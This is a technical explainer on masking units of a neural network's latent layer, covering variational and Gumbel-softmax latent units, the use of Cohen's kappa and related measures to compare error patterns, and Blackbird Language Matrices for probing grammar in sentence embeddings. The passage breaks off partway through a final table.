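# Masking units of a neural network's latent layer to find out what each part encodes

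## What masking part of a representation involves

Masking, or ablation, is a way to find out what the parts of a trained neural network contribute to its behaviour. A researcher replaces some of the network's internal values with something that does not depend on the current input (most simply zero), runs the network again and compares its answers with the original ones. If the network now fails on sentences with plural subjects and on little else, the replaced values were probably related to grammatical number. The idea comes from neuroscience, where researchers damage a region of an animal's brain and observe which abilities suffer. Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) argued in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* for applying it to artificial networks, because neuroscientists have decades of practice with systems too large to understand piece by piece.

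Masking is most attractive when a network compresses its input into a small layer. In *Disentangling continuous and discrete linguistic signals in transformer-based sentence embeddings*, Nastase and Merlo (2023) compressed sentence embeddings, the long vectors a language model uses to represent whole sentences, into a small vector with some components for categories and others for real numbers. This vector captured subject-verb agreement and verb alternations (pairs such as "she broke the vase" and "the vase broke") better than a vector with only one kind of component. The result does not show what each component encodes, and masking is one way to find out.

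### Units, encoders and decoders

A neural network is a chain of layers, each of which turns one vector of numbers into another. Each component of a vector is called a unit, or neuron, and its value for a given input is its activation. A researcher can study one unit, a set of units or the whole vector. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann et al., 2024) points out that *n* units form 2ⁿ possible sets. Five units form 32 sets, few enough to test them all, but 768 units, a common width for a transformer, form too many to test.

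A latent layer is an internal vector, usually small, that holds what a network has extracted from its input. The encoder is the part of the network before this layer, and the decoder is the part after it. In the simplest design, the decoder receives only the latent vector, so any information about the input in the decoder's output must come from that vector.

An autoencoder is an encoder and decoder trained together to reproduce their input. That objective alone does not make the space of latent vectors orderly. When Bowman, Vilnis and colleagues (2015), in *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space*, decoded points lying between the latent vectors of two sentences, most of what came out was ungrammatical. The variational autoencoder, which Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, introduced, imposes more order. Its encoder outputs a distribution instead of a single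 vector: a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each unit. The network then draws a random number ε from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1) and passes the decoder the value

z = μ + σε.

Because the randomness enters through ε, the result still varies smoothly with μ and σ, and ordinary gradient training works. Training balances two terms. One rewards accurate reconstruction. The other is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and it pulls each unit's distribution towards the standard normal. For a single unit the penalty is

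½ (μ² + σ² − log σ² − 1).

The KL penalty is zero at μ = 0 and σ = 1, where the unit outputs only noise regardless of the input. It is about 3.8 for a unit with μ = 2 and σ = 0.1, whose value is precise and far from zero. Training therefore keeps information in a unit only if it improves reconstruction enough to offset the penalty.

Sometimes a decoder doesn't use the latent layer. Bowman and colleagues trained a decoder that also received the preceding words of the sentence. In nearly all straightforward training runs, the KL term fell to zero, which meant the decoder had learned to do without the latent layer. Masking such a layer would correctly show no effect.

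Real-valued units suit properties that vary by degrees. A subject, though, is singular or plural, and *Disentangling Generative Factors in Natural Language with Discrete Variational Autoencoders* (2021) makes the general case that most of the factors behind a text are discrete. A latent layer can store such a factor in a discrete group: K units of which exactly one is 1 and the rest are 0, a "one-hot" vector. The difficulty lies in training, because choosing a category is a jump and gradient methods need smooth changes. Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, gave a widely used way round it. The encoder outputs a probability πₖ for each category. To draw a category at random, one can add noise gₖ from a particular distribution (the Gumbel) to each log πₖ and take the largest. Gumbel-softmax replaces "take the largest" with a smooth version,

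yₖ = exp((log πₖ + gₖ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((log πⱼ + gⱼ)/τ),

where the temperature τ sets how sharp the choice is. At high τ the values spread over all the categories; as τ approaches 0 they approach a one-hot vector. Jang and colleagues started training at a high temperature, lowered it gradually, and switched to true one-hot vectors for evaluation.

One layer can contain both continuous and discrete units. *Learning Disentangled Joint Continuous and Discrete Representations* (Dupont, 2018) describes JointVAE, a system whose encoder outputs means and standard deviations for the continuous units and category probabilities for the discrete groups. The system samples each separately and joins the samples into one vector for the decoder. Dupont trained it without labels on images of handwritten digits, using ten continuous units and one discrete group of ten categories. Digit type ended up largely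 in the discrete group, and slant, width and stroke thickness in continuous units. In early experiments, training left the discrete group unused until Dupont set a separate target for how much information each kind of unit should carry.

### The procedure

A masking experiment on a latent layer runs as follows.

1. Train the network and freeze its weights. The result is the intact model.
2. Run the intact model on a fixed set of test items and record its answer to each. If the latent layer involves sampling, use the means or reuse the same random draws throughout; otherwise two runs of one model will differ by chance.
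3. Mask a unit or a group of units: replace its value on every item and change nothing else. Do not retrain.
4. Run the masked model on the same items and record its answers.
5. Compare the two records by accuracy, by types of error, and by agreement item by item, often with Cohen's kappa, a statistic that discounts the agreement expected by chance.
6. Infer what the masked part contributed. Repeat with other parts, including randomly chosen ones of the same size as a control.

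Overall accuracy alone is weak evidence of what a unit encodes. Meyes and colleagues trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits with 94.6% accuracy, then disabled the 20 units of its first hidden layer one at a time. Disabling unit 12 reduced accuracy by 44.5 percentage points, mostly because accuracy on the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9 fell by more than 80 points each. Disabling unit 19 reduced accuracy by only 11.6 points, but nearly all the loss was on the digit 1, so this unit is easier to interpret even though it is less important. Disabling unit 3 lowered overall accuracy by 25.4 points but raised accuracy on the digit 5 by 5.7, so the network correctly classified some items that it had got wrong when intact. A record of the result for each item preserves such gains and losses, which an average over the test set hides.

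Masking is easy to get wrong in code, even though it is simple to describe. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) reports an audit on GPT-2 small, a language model with 144 attention heads (components that move information between positions in a text). The audit compared a naive way of zeroing a head with a corrected one, which acts before the layer's output projection mixes the heads together. The effects measured by the two methods had a correlation of 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. The controls in step 6 were also useful, because they showed that the selected heads affected the target task more than an unrelated one, but that their advantage over randomly chosen heads was weak (p = 0.078), and weaker still in a larger rerun (p = 0.274).

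"Ablation study" has a second meaning in machine learning: removing a component from the *design* of a model, training the reduced version from scratch and comparing the two trained models. Dupont's comparison of JointVAE with a purely continuous autoencoder is of this kind. It tests what a network can learn without discrete units, and over a wide range of settings the continuous model failed to separate digit type from the other properties. Masking instead tests how one trained network uses the units it has. The two methods can give very different results, because a network can sometimes learn to do a task without a part that the trained network depends on. Meyes and colleagues removed filters from VGG-19, a large image-recognition network, and then resumed training. Most of the lost accuracy came back within a single episode, even with up to 80% of the filters in one layer gone.

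### Present, used, and held nowhere else

A researcher who says that a unit "encodes" grammatical number may mean that the unit contains information about number, that the decoder uses that information, or that only that unit contains it. None of these claims implies both of the others.

For example, suppose a latent layer has two units, *a* and *b*, and each holds +1 for a plural subject and −1 for a singular one. Both units encode number, whatever weights the decoder gives them. The decoder computes a weighted sum of the two and chooses the plural verb if the sum is positive and the singular verb otherwise. If *a* has a weight of 1 and *b* has a weight of 0, zeroing *b* changes no answer, even though *b* encodes number perfectly. Zeroing *a* makes the sum 0 on every item, so the decoder always chooses the singular, even though *b* still holds the same information. If both weights are 1,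 the decoder uses both units, but zeroing either one alone changes no answer because the other still gives the sum the right sign.

Masking bears directly on use. It is one kind of causal intervention, which means setting an internal value by hand and observing the effect on the output. Mueller and colleagues express the result as an indirect effect,

IE = m(x | z = z₁) − m(x | do(z = z₂)),

where m is some measure of the output on input x, such as the probability of the correct answer, z₁ is the value the unit takes naturally and z₂ is the value the researcher imposes. In masking, z₂ does not depend on x. An effect different from zero establishes that the output depends on the unit, with the rest of the network as it stands. An effect of zero establishes much less, as the toy decoder with equal weights shows. Nor does a nonzero effect say *what* the decoder took from the unit. For that the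 researcher has to look at which items failed and how.

To test whether a network's activations contain information about a property, researchers usually train a separate classifier, called a probe, to predict the property from them. A probe that accurately predicts grammatical number from a unit shows that the unit contains this information, but not that the network uses it. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, attributes this limitation to training the probe separately from the model. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026), a study of networks that solve puzzles by repeatedly updating an internal state, found many task variables that a linear probe could read. Removing the directions the probes had found often had little effect on performance, or about as much as removing random directions. Conversely, Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*,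 found parts of an image network that strongly affected its count of objects, although a probe could recover the count from them only poorly.

The claim that only one unit holds some information is the hardest of the three to support. Masking the unit may damage the output even if other units hold a copy, because the decoder may not use that copy. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports a case in a language model where a probe could still read a yes-or-no property in full after one direction that carried it was removed. To support the claim, a researcher would have to probe all the other units and fail to find the information, and even then a more powerful probe might find it.

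### What the inference assumes

Getting from "these answers changed" to "this unit contributed that" takes several assumptions, and none of them is safe to grant in advance.

One assumption behind masking is that the replacement value is neutral, meaning that it removes information without adding any. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) observes that zero is an arbitrary value for the network, with no special reason to be treated as a resting state. If a unit's activations run between 4 and 6, a zero gives the decoder an input unlike anything in training, and the resulting errors may reflect the unfamiliar input more than the loss of information. In a latent layer with both continuous and discrete units, this problem affects the discrete units more. The KL term keeps continuous units spread around zero, so zero is a fairly ordinary value for them. The units of a discrete group always sum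 to 1, so setting them all to zero doesn't represent any category. A researcher who zeroes each part in turn and finds the discrete part more important may have partly measured how unusual each replacement was.

Experimenters also tend to assume that units do not compensate for each other, and that masking two together does as much harm as the sum of masking each alone. In Meyes and colleagues' digit network, however, disabling pairs of units did more damage than the sum of their separate effects. If two units can compensate for each other, masking them one at a time will make both look less important than they are.

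Lastly, the test items and the score must be able to show a loss in performance. In the GPT-2 audit, the model scored 0.0% on the comparison task, a set of arithmetic problems, so no mask could lower its score. It scored 99.5% on the copying task, where removing a head can weaken the model's preference for the right answer without changing its answer. The choice of score matters even in the middle of the range. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* describes masking one of a maze-solving network's two internal states at every step. The share of correct output symbols hardly changed, but the share of mazes with a valid path fell by 32.5 percentage points, because a single break makes a path invalid while affecting few symbols.

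## Measuring whether two models make the same mistakes

Suppose a network answers 1,000 multiple-choice grammar puzzles, and each of two masks reduces it to 700 correct answers. One masked network may fail mostly on plural subjects and the other mostly on long sentences, or both may fail on the same 300 puzzles. Accuracy is 0.7 in either case, so it can't distinguish masks that removed different abilities from masks that did the same damage. Cohen's kappa can often distinguish them because it is calculated from the two networks' results on each item.

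### Kappa on correctness

The simplest record of a model's errors is a list of right/wrong labels, one per item. Let p₁ and p₂ be the accuracies of two models on the same items. The observed agreement pₒ is the share of items that both get right or both get wrong. Some agreement would occur even if the two sets of errors had nothing to do with each other, because two accurate models are both right on most items. For unrelated errors the expected agreement is

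pₑ = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂),

and kappa is the agreement beyond chance, as a fraction of the most there could be:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

Kappa is 1 if the models fail on exactly the same items, 0 if their failures overlap as much as chance predicts, and negative if they overlap less.

If an intact model has accuracy 0.9 on 1,000 puzzles and a masked version has accuracy 0.7, the agreement expected by chance is pₑ = 0.63 + 0.03 = 0.66. Agreement is highest if the masked model fails on all 100 puzzles that the intact model got wrong, plus 200 more. The two then agree on 800 puzzles, and κ = 0.14/0.34, or about 0.41. Agreement is lowest if the masked model gets all of those 100 puzzles right. The two then agree on 600, and κ is about −0.18. In general, the observed agreement pₒ can't exceed 1 − |p₁ − p₂| or fall below |p₁ + p₂ − 1|, where p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies.

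A kappa of 0.41 would normally look mediocre, but here it is the maximum. If a more damaging mask left accuracy at 0.5, the maximum would be 0.2, even if the masked model still failed on everything the intact model failed on. A low kappa between an intact and a masked model may therefore reflect nothing more than lost accuracy. The problem gets worse as the intact model gets better. With an intact accuracy of 0.99 and a masked accuracy of 0.7, kappa can't exceed 0.05. If one model makes no errors at all, kappa is 0 whatever the other does, as Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, proved. (If neither makes errors, it is undefined.)

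It is usually more informative to compare one mask with another. For two masks that each leave accuracy at 0.7, pₑ is 0.58 and kappa can be anything from about −0.43, where the two never fail on the same item, to 1. The masks should leave roughly equal accuracy, though. Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025), in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, derived a limit that depends only on the difference d between the two accuracies:

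κ ≤ (1 − d)² / (1 + d²).

With a difference of 0.2, kappa is at most 0.62, and it reaches that value only for accuracies of 0.6 and 0.4.

Klein and colleagues also interpret kappa in terms of copying. Suppose one model copies the other's result on a random share of the items and is right or wrong independently on the rest. If the two models have equal accuracy, kappa equals the share copied, so a kappa of 0.6 between two masks is what we would see if 60% of the results were copied. If their accuracies differ, kappa is the copied share times a correction factor, which is about 0.53 when a model with accuracy 0.7 copies from one with accuracy 0.9. The factor is exactly 1 if the model copied from is right on half of the items, whatever the other model's accuracy. Klein and colleagues therefore recommend a test on which the reference (in their case, people) is right about half the time. For masking,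 this would mean a test hard enough that the intact model often fails, which usually rules out the test it was trained to pass.

### Kappa on answers

Right/wrong labels discard the answer itself. With several answer options, pₒ becomes the share of items on which the two models give the same answer, and the expected agreement becomes

pₑ = Σₖ P₁(k) P₂(k),

where P₁(k) and P₂(k) are the shares of items on which each model gives answer k. The rest of the formula is unchanged.

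Suppose each puzzle has one right answer and three wrong ones, one each of kinds A, B and C, and two masked models fail on the same 30% of puzzles. Kappa on correctness is then 1, but kappa on answers depends on which wrong answers the two models give.

| Wrong answers on the shared 30% | pₒ | pₑ | Kappa on correctness | Kappa on answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind every time, the three kinds equally common | 1.00 | 0.52 | 1 | 1 |
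| Each model picks a kind at random | 0.80 | 0.52 | 1 | 0.58 |
| One model always picks A, the other always B | 0.70 | 0.49 | 1 | 0.41 |

In the last row, the masks have probably damaged different things, even though the damage shows up on the same puzzles. A researcher relying on kappa for correctness would have treated the masks as equivalent.

These values depend on sorting answers by kind. If the researcher instead recorded the position of the chosen answer on the page, and each model used the four positions equally often, pₑ would be 0.25 and the kappa in the last row would be 0.6. This kappa is higher because pₑ no longer accounts for the agreement on right answers that any two accurate models would show. Sorting by kind requires a test with systematically designed wrong answers, such as Blackbird Language Matrices, puzzles in which each wrong answer breaks a known rule.

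### Error consistency in people and networks

Kappa comes from the social sciences and medicine, where it measures agreement between human raters. In *Beyond accuracy*, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) applied it to the error patterns of image networks and called it error consistency. They wanted to know whether networks that recognise objects about as accurately as people also recognise them in the same way.

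Geirhos and colleagues used data from an earlier experiment in which ten people saw each image for 200 milliseconds and chose one of 16 categories. The images were 160 outline drawings, 160 black silhouettes and 1,280 "cue conflict" images, which combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. Sixteen convolutional networks, all trained on the ImageNet photo collection, classified the same images. These networks choose among 1,000 narrow classes, so the researchers averaged the probabilities of the classes within each of the 16 categories and took the category with the highest average as the network's answer.

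They simulated about 88 million pairs of observers with unrelated errors, over the whole range of accuracies, to find out how far kappa differs from 0 by chance. For each level of expected agreement, they took the range that contained 95% of the simulated kappas. They could not use the interval from Cohen's original paper because later statisticians had shown it to be wrong, although many publications still relied on it.

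The networks agreed with each other more than people agreed with each other. On the outlines, the highest kappa was 0.793, between DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18, two networks with different designs and very different depths. On the cue conflict images, kappa was 0.331 between people but 0.068 between people and ResNet-50, a standard network. Kappa between people and CORnet-S, which its designers had modelled on the primate visual system, was no higher, at 0.066, while kappa between CORnet-S and ResNet-50 was 0.711. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that the networks use similar strategies, and that people very likely use a different one.

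ResNet-50 and people clearly behave differently on the cue conflict images, but their accuracies already show that, and the low kappa adds little. An answer counted as right if it named the shape, and people were right on 78% of the images on average, while ResNet-50 was right on 18%. At those accuracies, kappa can be at most about 0.12, so the measured 0.068 is more than half the maximum. The silhouettes are a fairer test because the average accuracies were closer, at 75% for people and 54% for networks. On the silhouettes, the networks were more consistent with people, and the ones that did better on ImageNet were more consistent still.

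According to Geirhos and colleagues, a high kappa does not prove that two models use similar strategies, because similar errors are necessary for similar strategies but not sufficient. Their example is the sorting algorithms Quicksort and Mergesort, which always give the same output although they work differently. Likewise, two masks can cause identical errors by breaking different steps of one computation. Different errors are stronger evidence. If two masks leave the model equally accurate but their kappa is well below what repeated runs of one model would give, they did different damage.

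### Agreement that comes from a shared bias

Two networks that answer "clock" to every image are both right on the clocks and wrong on everything else. Their kappa on correctness is 1, although neither uses the image.

Qian and colleagues argue that a milder form of this bias produced the high kappas between networks. Their alternative, decision variable correlation (DVC), compares how strongly each system leans towards an answer instead of whether the answer is right. For a pair of categories such as cars and chairs, they compress each system's internal activations to 25 dimensions and fit the axis that best separates the two categories. An image's position along this axis is its decision variable. DVC is the correlation between two systems' decision variables across images of one category, averaged over all categories and pairs. A constant preference for "car" shifts every image's decision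 variable by the same amount, so it doesn't change the correlation.

Noise in either system lowers the correlation, so they also correct for noise. They split each system's units into two halves and get a decision variable from each half. They divide the typical correlation between the systems by the typical correlation between two halves of the same system.

Qian and colleagues tested 43 networks against recordings from the visual cortex of two monkeys that had viewed 3,200 images. Average DVC was 0.57 between the monkeys and 0.29 between networks and monkeys. Qian and colleagues also calculated kappa on the same data, after fitting a new classifier to each network and each monkey's neurons. Kappa was 0.23 between networks, 0.22 between the monkeys, and 0.13 between networks and monkeys. The networks were no longer unusually alike, though they still resembled the monkeys less than the monkeys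 resembled each other.

Qian and colleagues then returned to the outline drawings from the 2020 study. Averaging the probabilities of narrow classes had made the networks overuse certain categories. When they replaced the averaging with a fitted classifier, accuracy rose, the bias shrank and kappa between networks fell significantly. When they simulated two observers with the same growing bias, kappa changed strongly while DVC stayed constant. These results are good evidence that the rule for turning activations into answers inflated the 2020 kappas between networks. The comparison with monkeys is a less reliable guide to people because it used two animals that watched passively, and a classifier supplied their "decisions".

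Masking can cause the same problem, because a masked decoder may give a default answer regardless of the item, like the toy decoder in the previous section that chose the singular verb on every item once its input was zero. Any two masks that produce the same default answer will have a kappa of 1. Counting how often each masked model gives each answer will usually reveal this.

In a task with two options, a researcher can correlate the decoder's own scores, computing the correlation separately for each right answer. A constant preference for one option doesn't affect this correlation either, and the correlation also detects changes too small to alter any answer. Fitting a new classifier, as Qian and colleagues did, is not a good remedy here because the classifier would be a probe that bypasses the trained decoder.

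Researchers still use kappa on correctness to compare networks with people. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) tested 58 networks on images with six artificial distortions, such as mosaics and pasted-on stickers, and collected 11,400 trials from 19 people. The best networks matched or beat the best people, yet kappa between networks and people ranged only from 0 to 0.4, and Li and colleagues infer that the networks succeed by using different strategies from people. However, they also get each network's answer by averaging the probabilities of narrow classes, a rule that Qian and colleagues criticised. A large gap in accuracy also limits how high kappa can go, whether the network is more or less accurate than people.

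A model can be more accurate than people and still make human-like errors. *More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) tested 45 models on 80 silhouettes. Thirty-four were more accurate than the human observers, and four of these agreed with people at least as well as people agreed with each other. With only 80 images, though, the exact count could easily change.

### The noise ceiling

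Kappa is rarely 1 even for two equivalent models, because the same person or network may answer differently the second time. The agreement between equivalent systems is called the noise ceiling. In studies of vision, the ceiling is usually the average kappa between pairs of people. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) divide each network's agreement with people by the agreement among people on the same kind of image, which makes results for easy and hard images more comparable.

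For masking, the natural ceiling is the intact model against itself. If the latent layer involves random sampling, the researcher can run the intact model twice with different random draws. Suppose both runs have an accuracy of 0.9 and they agree on 960 of 1,000 items. Then pₑ is 0.82 and kappa is 0.78. If a masked model also scores about 0.9 and has a kappa of 0.75 with the intact one, the mask has done little more than a fresh random draw would do. (With the same draws in every run, this ceiling is 1, and any changed answer is an effect of the mask on those draws.)

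Another ceiling comes from retraining the network with a different random seed, which changes its starting weights and usually the order of its training examples. A masked model may well resemble the intact one more than a retrained copy does, because it shares nearly all the intact model's weights, but that would not show that the mask is harmless. Retrained copies are useful for claims about the architecture or the task, not just about one trained network. Even then, similar errors don't mean that the same unit does the same job in each copy. Geirhos and colleagues found it puzzling that copies of one network trained from different seeds often differ substantially inside, even though networks of entirely different designs made such similar errors.

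A model can exceed a ceiling based on average agreement between people. A network that copied one of two people exactly would have a kappa of 1 with that person and the same kappa with the other as the two people have with each other. Its average kappa would therefore be higher than the kappa between the people. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) makes the general point that a model can be more consistent with people than they are with each other, so exceeding the ceiling doesn't prove an error in the analysis.

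The ceiling can also be too low to be useful. Xu, Dickens and colleagues found that on images so distorted that people could only guess, people hardly agreed with each other either, and they left those images out when they ranked networks. Masks that reduce a model to guessing should be left out too, because kappa then doesn't measure what the masked units contributed. If the guesses are random, kappa between two models masked this way will be near 0, and if both models fall back on the same default, it will be 1.

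Sampling error is often larger than researchers assume. To estimate it, Klein and colleagues draw items at random from the test set, with replacement, until they have a new set of the original size. They recalculate kappa, repeat this many times and report the range that holds the middle 95% of the values. In their simulations with a true kappa of 0.5, this interval was still about 0.2 wide at 400 items. They recommend at least 1,000 items and model accuracy of around 75%, and no higher than 90%. When they applied the method to a well-known comparison of 52 networks with people, people were still more consistent with each other than with the networks, but every network's interval overlapped those of its neighbours in the ranking.

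The same resampling works for masks. To find out whether mask 1's mistakes are more like mask 2's than mask 3's, the researcher should calculate both kappas on each resampled set and look at the interval of their difference. Testing whether a kappa is above 0 is much less useful, because two masked versions of one network share most of their weights and weaknesses, so they will almost always agree more than unrelated models would. A better test is whether they agree more than two versions with random masks that leave about the same accuracy.

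### Other measures

Kappa is often considered misleading when one label is rare, as "wrong" is for an accurate model. *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening* (2026), which compares a model's decisions with a human screener's, therefore reports two alternatives beside it. Prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK) is 2pₒ − 1. Gwet's AC1 has a chance term that shrinks as one label becomes rare. Both are suited to measuring whether two raters mostly give the same label, but they are poor at detecting shared errors. For two models with accuracy 0.9 and unrelated errors, kappa is 0, but PABAK is 0.64 and AC1 is 0.78. The same paper also uses Fleiss' kappa, which extends the idea of kappa to more than two raters and could summarise a whole set of masks in one number.

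McNemar's test addresses a more basic question, whether two models differ in accuracy at all. It uses only the items on which exactly one of them is right. If the intact model alone is right on *b* items and the masked model alone on *c*, the test statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c),

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. For accuracies of 0.9 and 0.7 on 1,000 items with unrelated errors, *b* is 270, *c* is 70 and the statistic is about 118. It is a good first check that a small drop after masking is real. It can't show whether two masks cause the same errors, though. If both leave accuracy at 0.7, *b* equals *c* and the statistic is 0, whether kappa is −0.43 or 0.9. The count *c* is worth reporting in its own right, because it is the number of items that masking *fixed*.

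A confusion matrix records how often a model gives each answer to items of each true class. It shows which confusions a mask has added, for example plural subjects that now get singular verbs. But it pools the items within a class, so two models can have identical matrices and fail on different items.

*Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* (Tuli, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2021) compared confusion matrices by turning each one into a distribution of errors and measuring the Jensen–Shannon distance, a symmetrical relative of the KL divergence. It used two versions of this distance on cue conflict images. When the distribution covered only which of the 16 classes a system got wrong, vision transformers were closer to people than a convolutional network was, and kappa on correctness gave the same ranking. When it covered all 240 possible confusions of one class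 with another, the convolutional network was closer. This finer distance did not correlate with kappa, so a study that reported only one of them could reach either conclusion, depending on which it chose.

Xu, Bikakis and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems*, compare models item by item. Their misclassification agreement is kappa on answers, calculated only for items that both models got wrong. They compare it to marking an exam, where two students who keep choosing the same wrong option probably share a misunderstanding that a list of their failed questions would not reveal. For masks, this removes the many right answers that otherwise dominate kappa on answers. However, it leaves fewer items to work with, and its value can be misleading or undefined when a mask always produces one kind of error. In the last row of the table above, the two models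 never choose the same wrong answer, yet misclassification agreement is 0 rather than negative, because the expected agreement is also 0. If both models always chose kind A, it would be undefined. It should therefore be reported with the raw share of matching errors. They also offer a class-level version, based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence, for cases where only confusion matrices are available, as with some older models.

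Agreement about which items are hard doesn't imply agreement about the wrong answer, or vice versa. Xu, Dickens and colleagues found that people failed on much the same images when contrast was very low but gave different wrong answers, as one would expect if the object had become invisible and they were guessing. With one of the milder distortions, people agreed relatively little on which images were hard, but when two people failed on the same image, they tended to give the same wrong answer. Xu, Dickens and colleagues call this a false lead, where the distorted image suggests a particular wrong object. Similarly, a mask could remove the information the decoder needs, or leave a value that leads the decoder to a specific wrong answer. Kappa on correctness can be the same in both cases.

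## Masking the discrete and continuous parts of a sentence representation

Word meanings differ by degree (a mug is much like a cup and a little like a bucket), while grammatical structure consists mostly of separate categories. Nastase and Merlo wanted to know whether a latent layer with both discrete and continuous units could separate grammatical structure from word meaning. Their mixed layer did better than layers with only one kind of unit, but this doesn't show whether the discrete units encoded the grammar and the continuous units encoded the words.

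Masking one part at a time could help show what each part encodes, but only if a mistake reveals something about its cause. Merlo, Nastase and their colleagues have designed puzzles to make this possible.

### The agreement puzzle

Blackbird Language Matrices (BLMs) are modelled on Raven's Progressive Matrices, the intelligence test in which people complete a pattern of shapes. A BLM puzzle consists of seven sentences that follow a pattern and a set of candidates for the eighth. Merlo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Blackbird Language Matrices*, give a template for subject-verb agreement that produces puzzles like this one:

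1. The box with the label is heavy.
2. The boxes with the label are heavy.
3. The box with the labels is heavy.
4. The boxes with the labels are heavy.
5. The box with the label from the shop is heavy.
6. The boxes with the label from the shop are heavy.
7. The box with the labels from the shop is heavy.

"Label" and "shop" are attractors, nouns between the subject and the verb that can lead a speaker to make the verb agree with them. The subject changes number every sentence, and the first attractor changes number every two sentences. The second attractor first appears in sentence 5 and stays singular. The eighth sentence should therefore be "The boxes with the labels from the shop are heavy."

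The template has eight candidates, all with a plural subject.

| Label | First attractor | Second attractor | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | plural | singular | plural |
| Coord | plural | singular, joined by "and" | plural |
| WNA (wrong number of attractors) | plural | missing | plural |
| WN1 (wrong number on the first attractor) | singular | singular | plural |
| WN2 (wrong number on the second attractor) | plural | plural | plural |
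| AEV (agreement error on the verb) | plural | plural | singular |
| AEN1 (agreement error on the first attractor) | singular | plural | singular |
| AEN2 (agreement error on the second attractor) | plural | singular | singular |

Merlo and colleagues call WNA, WN1 and WN2 sequence errors, which are grammatical sentences that fail to continue the pattern. AEV, AEN1 and AEN2 are agreement errors, in which the verb does not match its subject. If masking a part of the latent layer mostly adds agreement errors, that part probably helped to match verbs with subjects. If masking it mostly adds sequence errors, the part probably helped to follow the pattern.

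Some wrong answers break more than one rule, so a label does not always correspond to a single kind of error. AEN2 differs from the correct answer only in its verb, but AEV also has the wrong second attractor, and AEN1 has the wrong verb and both attractors wrong. Suppose a mask removes only the number of the verb. On a puzzle that the intact network solved, the masked network should now choose AEN2. On a puzzle where the intact network already chose WN2, it should choose AEV. The same damage would then appear under two labels, and a researcher would recognise it only by comparing the two networks puzzle by puzzle. Counting errors by feature (wrong verb, wrong first attractor, wrong second attractor) as well as by label is safer.

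A masked network can also make an agreement error for a reason unrelated to agreement. If it no longer tracks its position in the sequence, it might predict another sentence like the seventh, with a singular subject and a singular verb. No candidate has a singular subject, so the closest match may be one with a singular verb, which the researcher would record as an agreement error.

The template is better on this point than an earlier version, which Nastase and Merlo used in another 2023 paper. That version had six candidates, and its WNA answer lacked an attractor but also had a singular subject and a singular verb. A network that chose it could have got the number of attractors wrong, the grammatical number of the subject wrong, or both.

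### The verb alternation puzzles

Verbs like "melt" allow both "the chef melted the butter" and "the butter melted". The butter, which is what changes, is the object of the first sentence and the subject of the second. In Merlo and colleagues' puzzle for these change-of-state verbs, the seven context sentences go through active and passive versions and end with the short form. The solver has to continue with another short sentence, such as "the butter melted by chance". One wrong candidate, "the chef melted by chance", has the right structure but a subject with the wrong role. Another, "the butter melted by the chef", has nearly the right structure but the wrong kind of "by" phrase.

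Sentences with verbs like "eat" can also be shortened, but they keep the person who acts, as in "the guest ate the soup" and "the guest ate". The puzzle for these verbs has the same eight sentence structures as candidate answers, but the correct answer for "melt" is wrong for "eat". A third puzzle covers verbs like "load", which can appear in both "she loaded hay onto the truck" and "she loaded the truck with hay".

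These puzzles depend more on word meaning than the agreement puzzle does. A solver has to know, or work out from the context, that butter is the thing that melts. If the continuous units encode word meaning, masking them should hurt performance more on these puzzles than on the agreement puzzle. This comparison requires one network trained on both kinds of puzzle, because the continuous units of two separately trained networks may not encode the same information.

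### From seven sentences to an answer

Nastase and Merlo described a solver of this general design, with continuous units only, in a companion paper, *Grammatical information in BERT sentence embeddings as two-dimensional arrays* (2023). The language model BERT turns each French sentence into 768 numbers. An encoder compresses all seven sentences, 5,376 numbers in total, into means and standard deviations for five latent units. The decoder turns a sample from those units into a 768-number prediction of the missing sentence's embedding. The network's answer is the candidate whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity to this prediction.

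The training objective has two terms. One is the usual KL penalty on the latent layer. The other is a max-margin loss,

L = Σᵢ max(0, 1 − s(c) + s(i)),

where s(c) is the score of the correct answer and s(i) the score of wrong answer *i*. A wrong answer stops adding to the loss only when the correct one beats it by 1. Two sentences that differ in a single ending usually have similar embeddings, so their scores are close and the loss stays well above zero. Training therefore keeps working on the small differences between candidates.

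This has a consequence for what the latent layer is likely to contain. Merlo and colleagues use a plain dot product for the score, and in that case

s(c) − s(i) = (e_c − e_i) · p,

where e_c and e_i are the embeddings of the two candidates and p is the network's guess. Anything the two candidates have in common cancels out. If every candidate is about boxes, labels and a shop, the network gains nothing by predicting boxes. It gains only by predicting the differences, which in the agreement puzzle are all grammatical. (Word meaning might still help a little if, for example, BERT encodes the plural of "box" differently from the plural of "idea".)

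So training on this task does little to make the latent layer store word meaning, and its continuous units may well hold grammar in a graded form. A variant in the companion paper adds a second decoder that must reconstruct the seven original embeddings, which rewards keeping the words. Whether masking finds lexical information in the continuous part could therefore depend more on the training objective than on how language models represent sentences.

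### What each mask should change

Different divisions of labour predict different results for the agreement puzzle.

| What the two parts do | Masking the discrete part | Masking the continuous part | Kappa on answers between the two masked networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The discrete part holds structure, the continuous part word meaning | Many new errors | Few new errors | Limited by the gap in accuracy |
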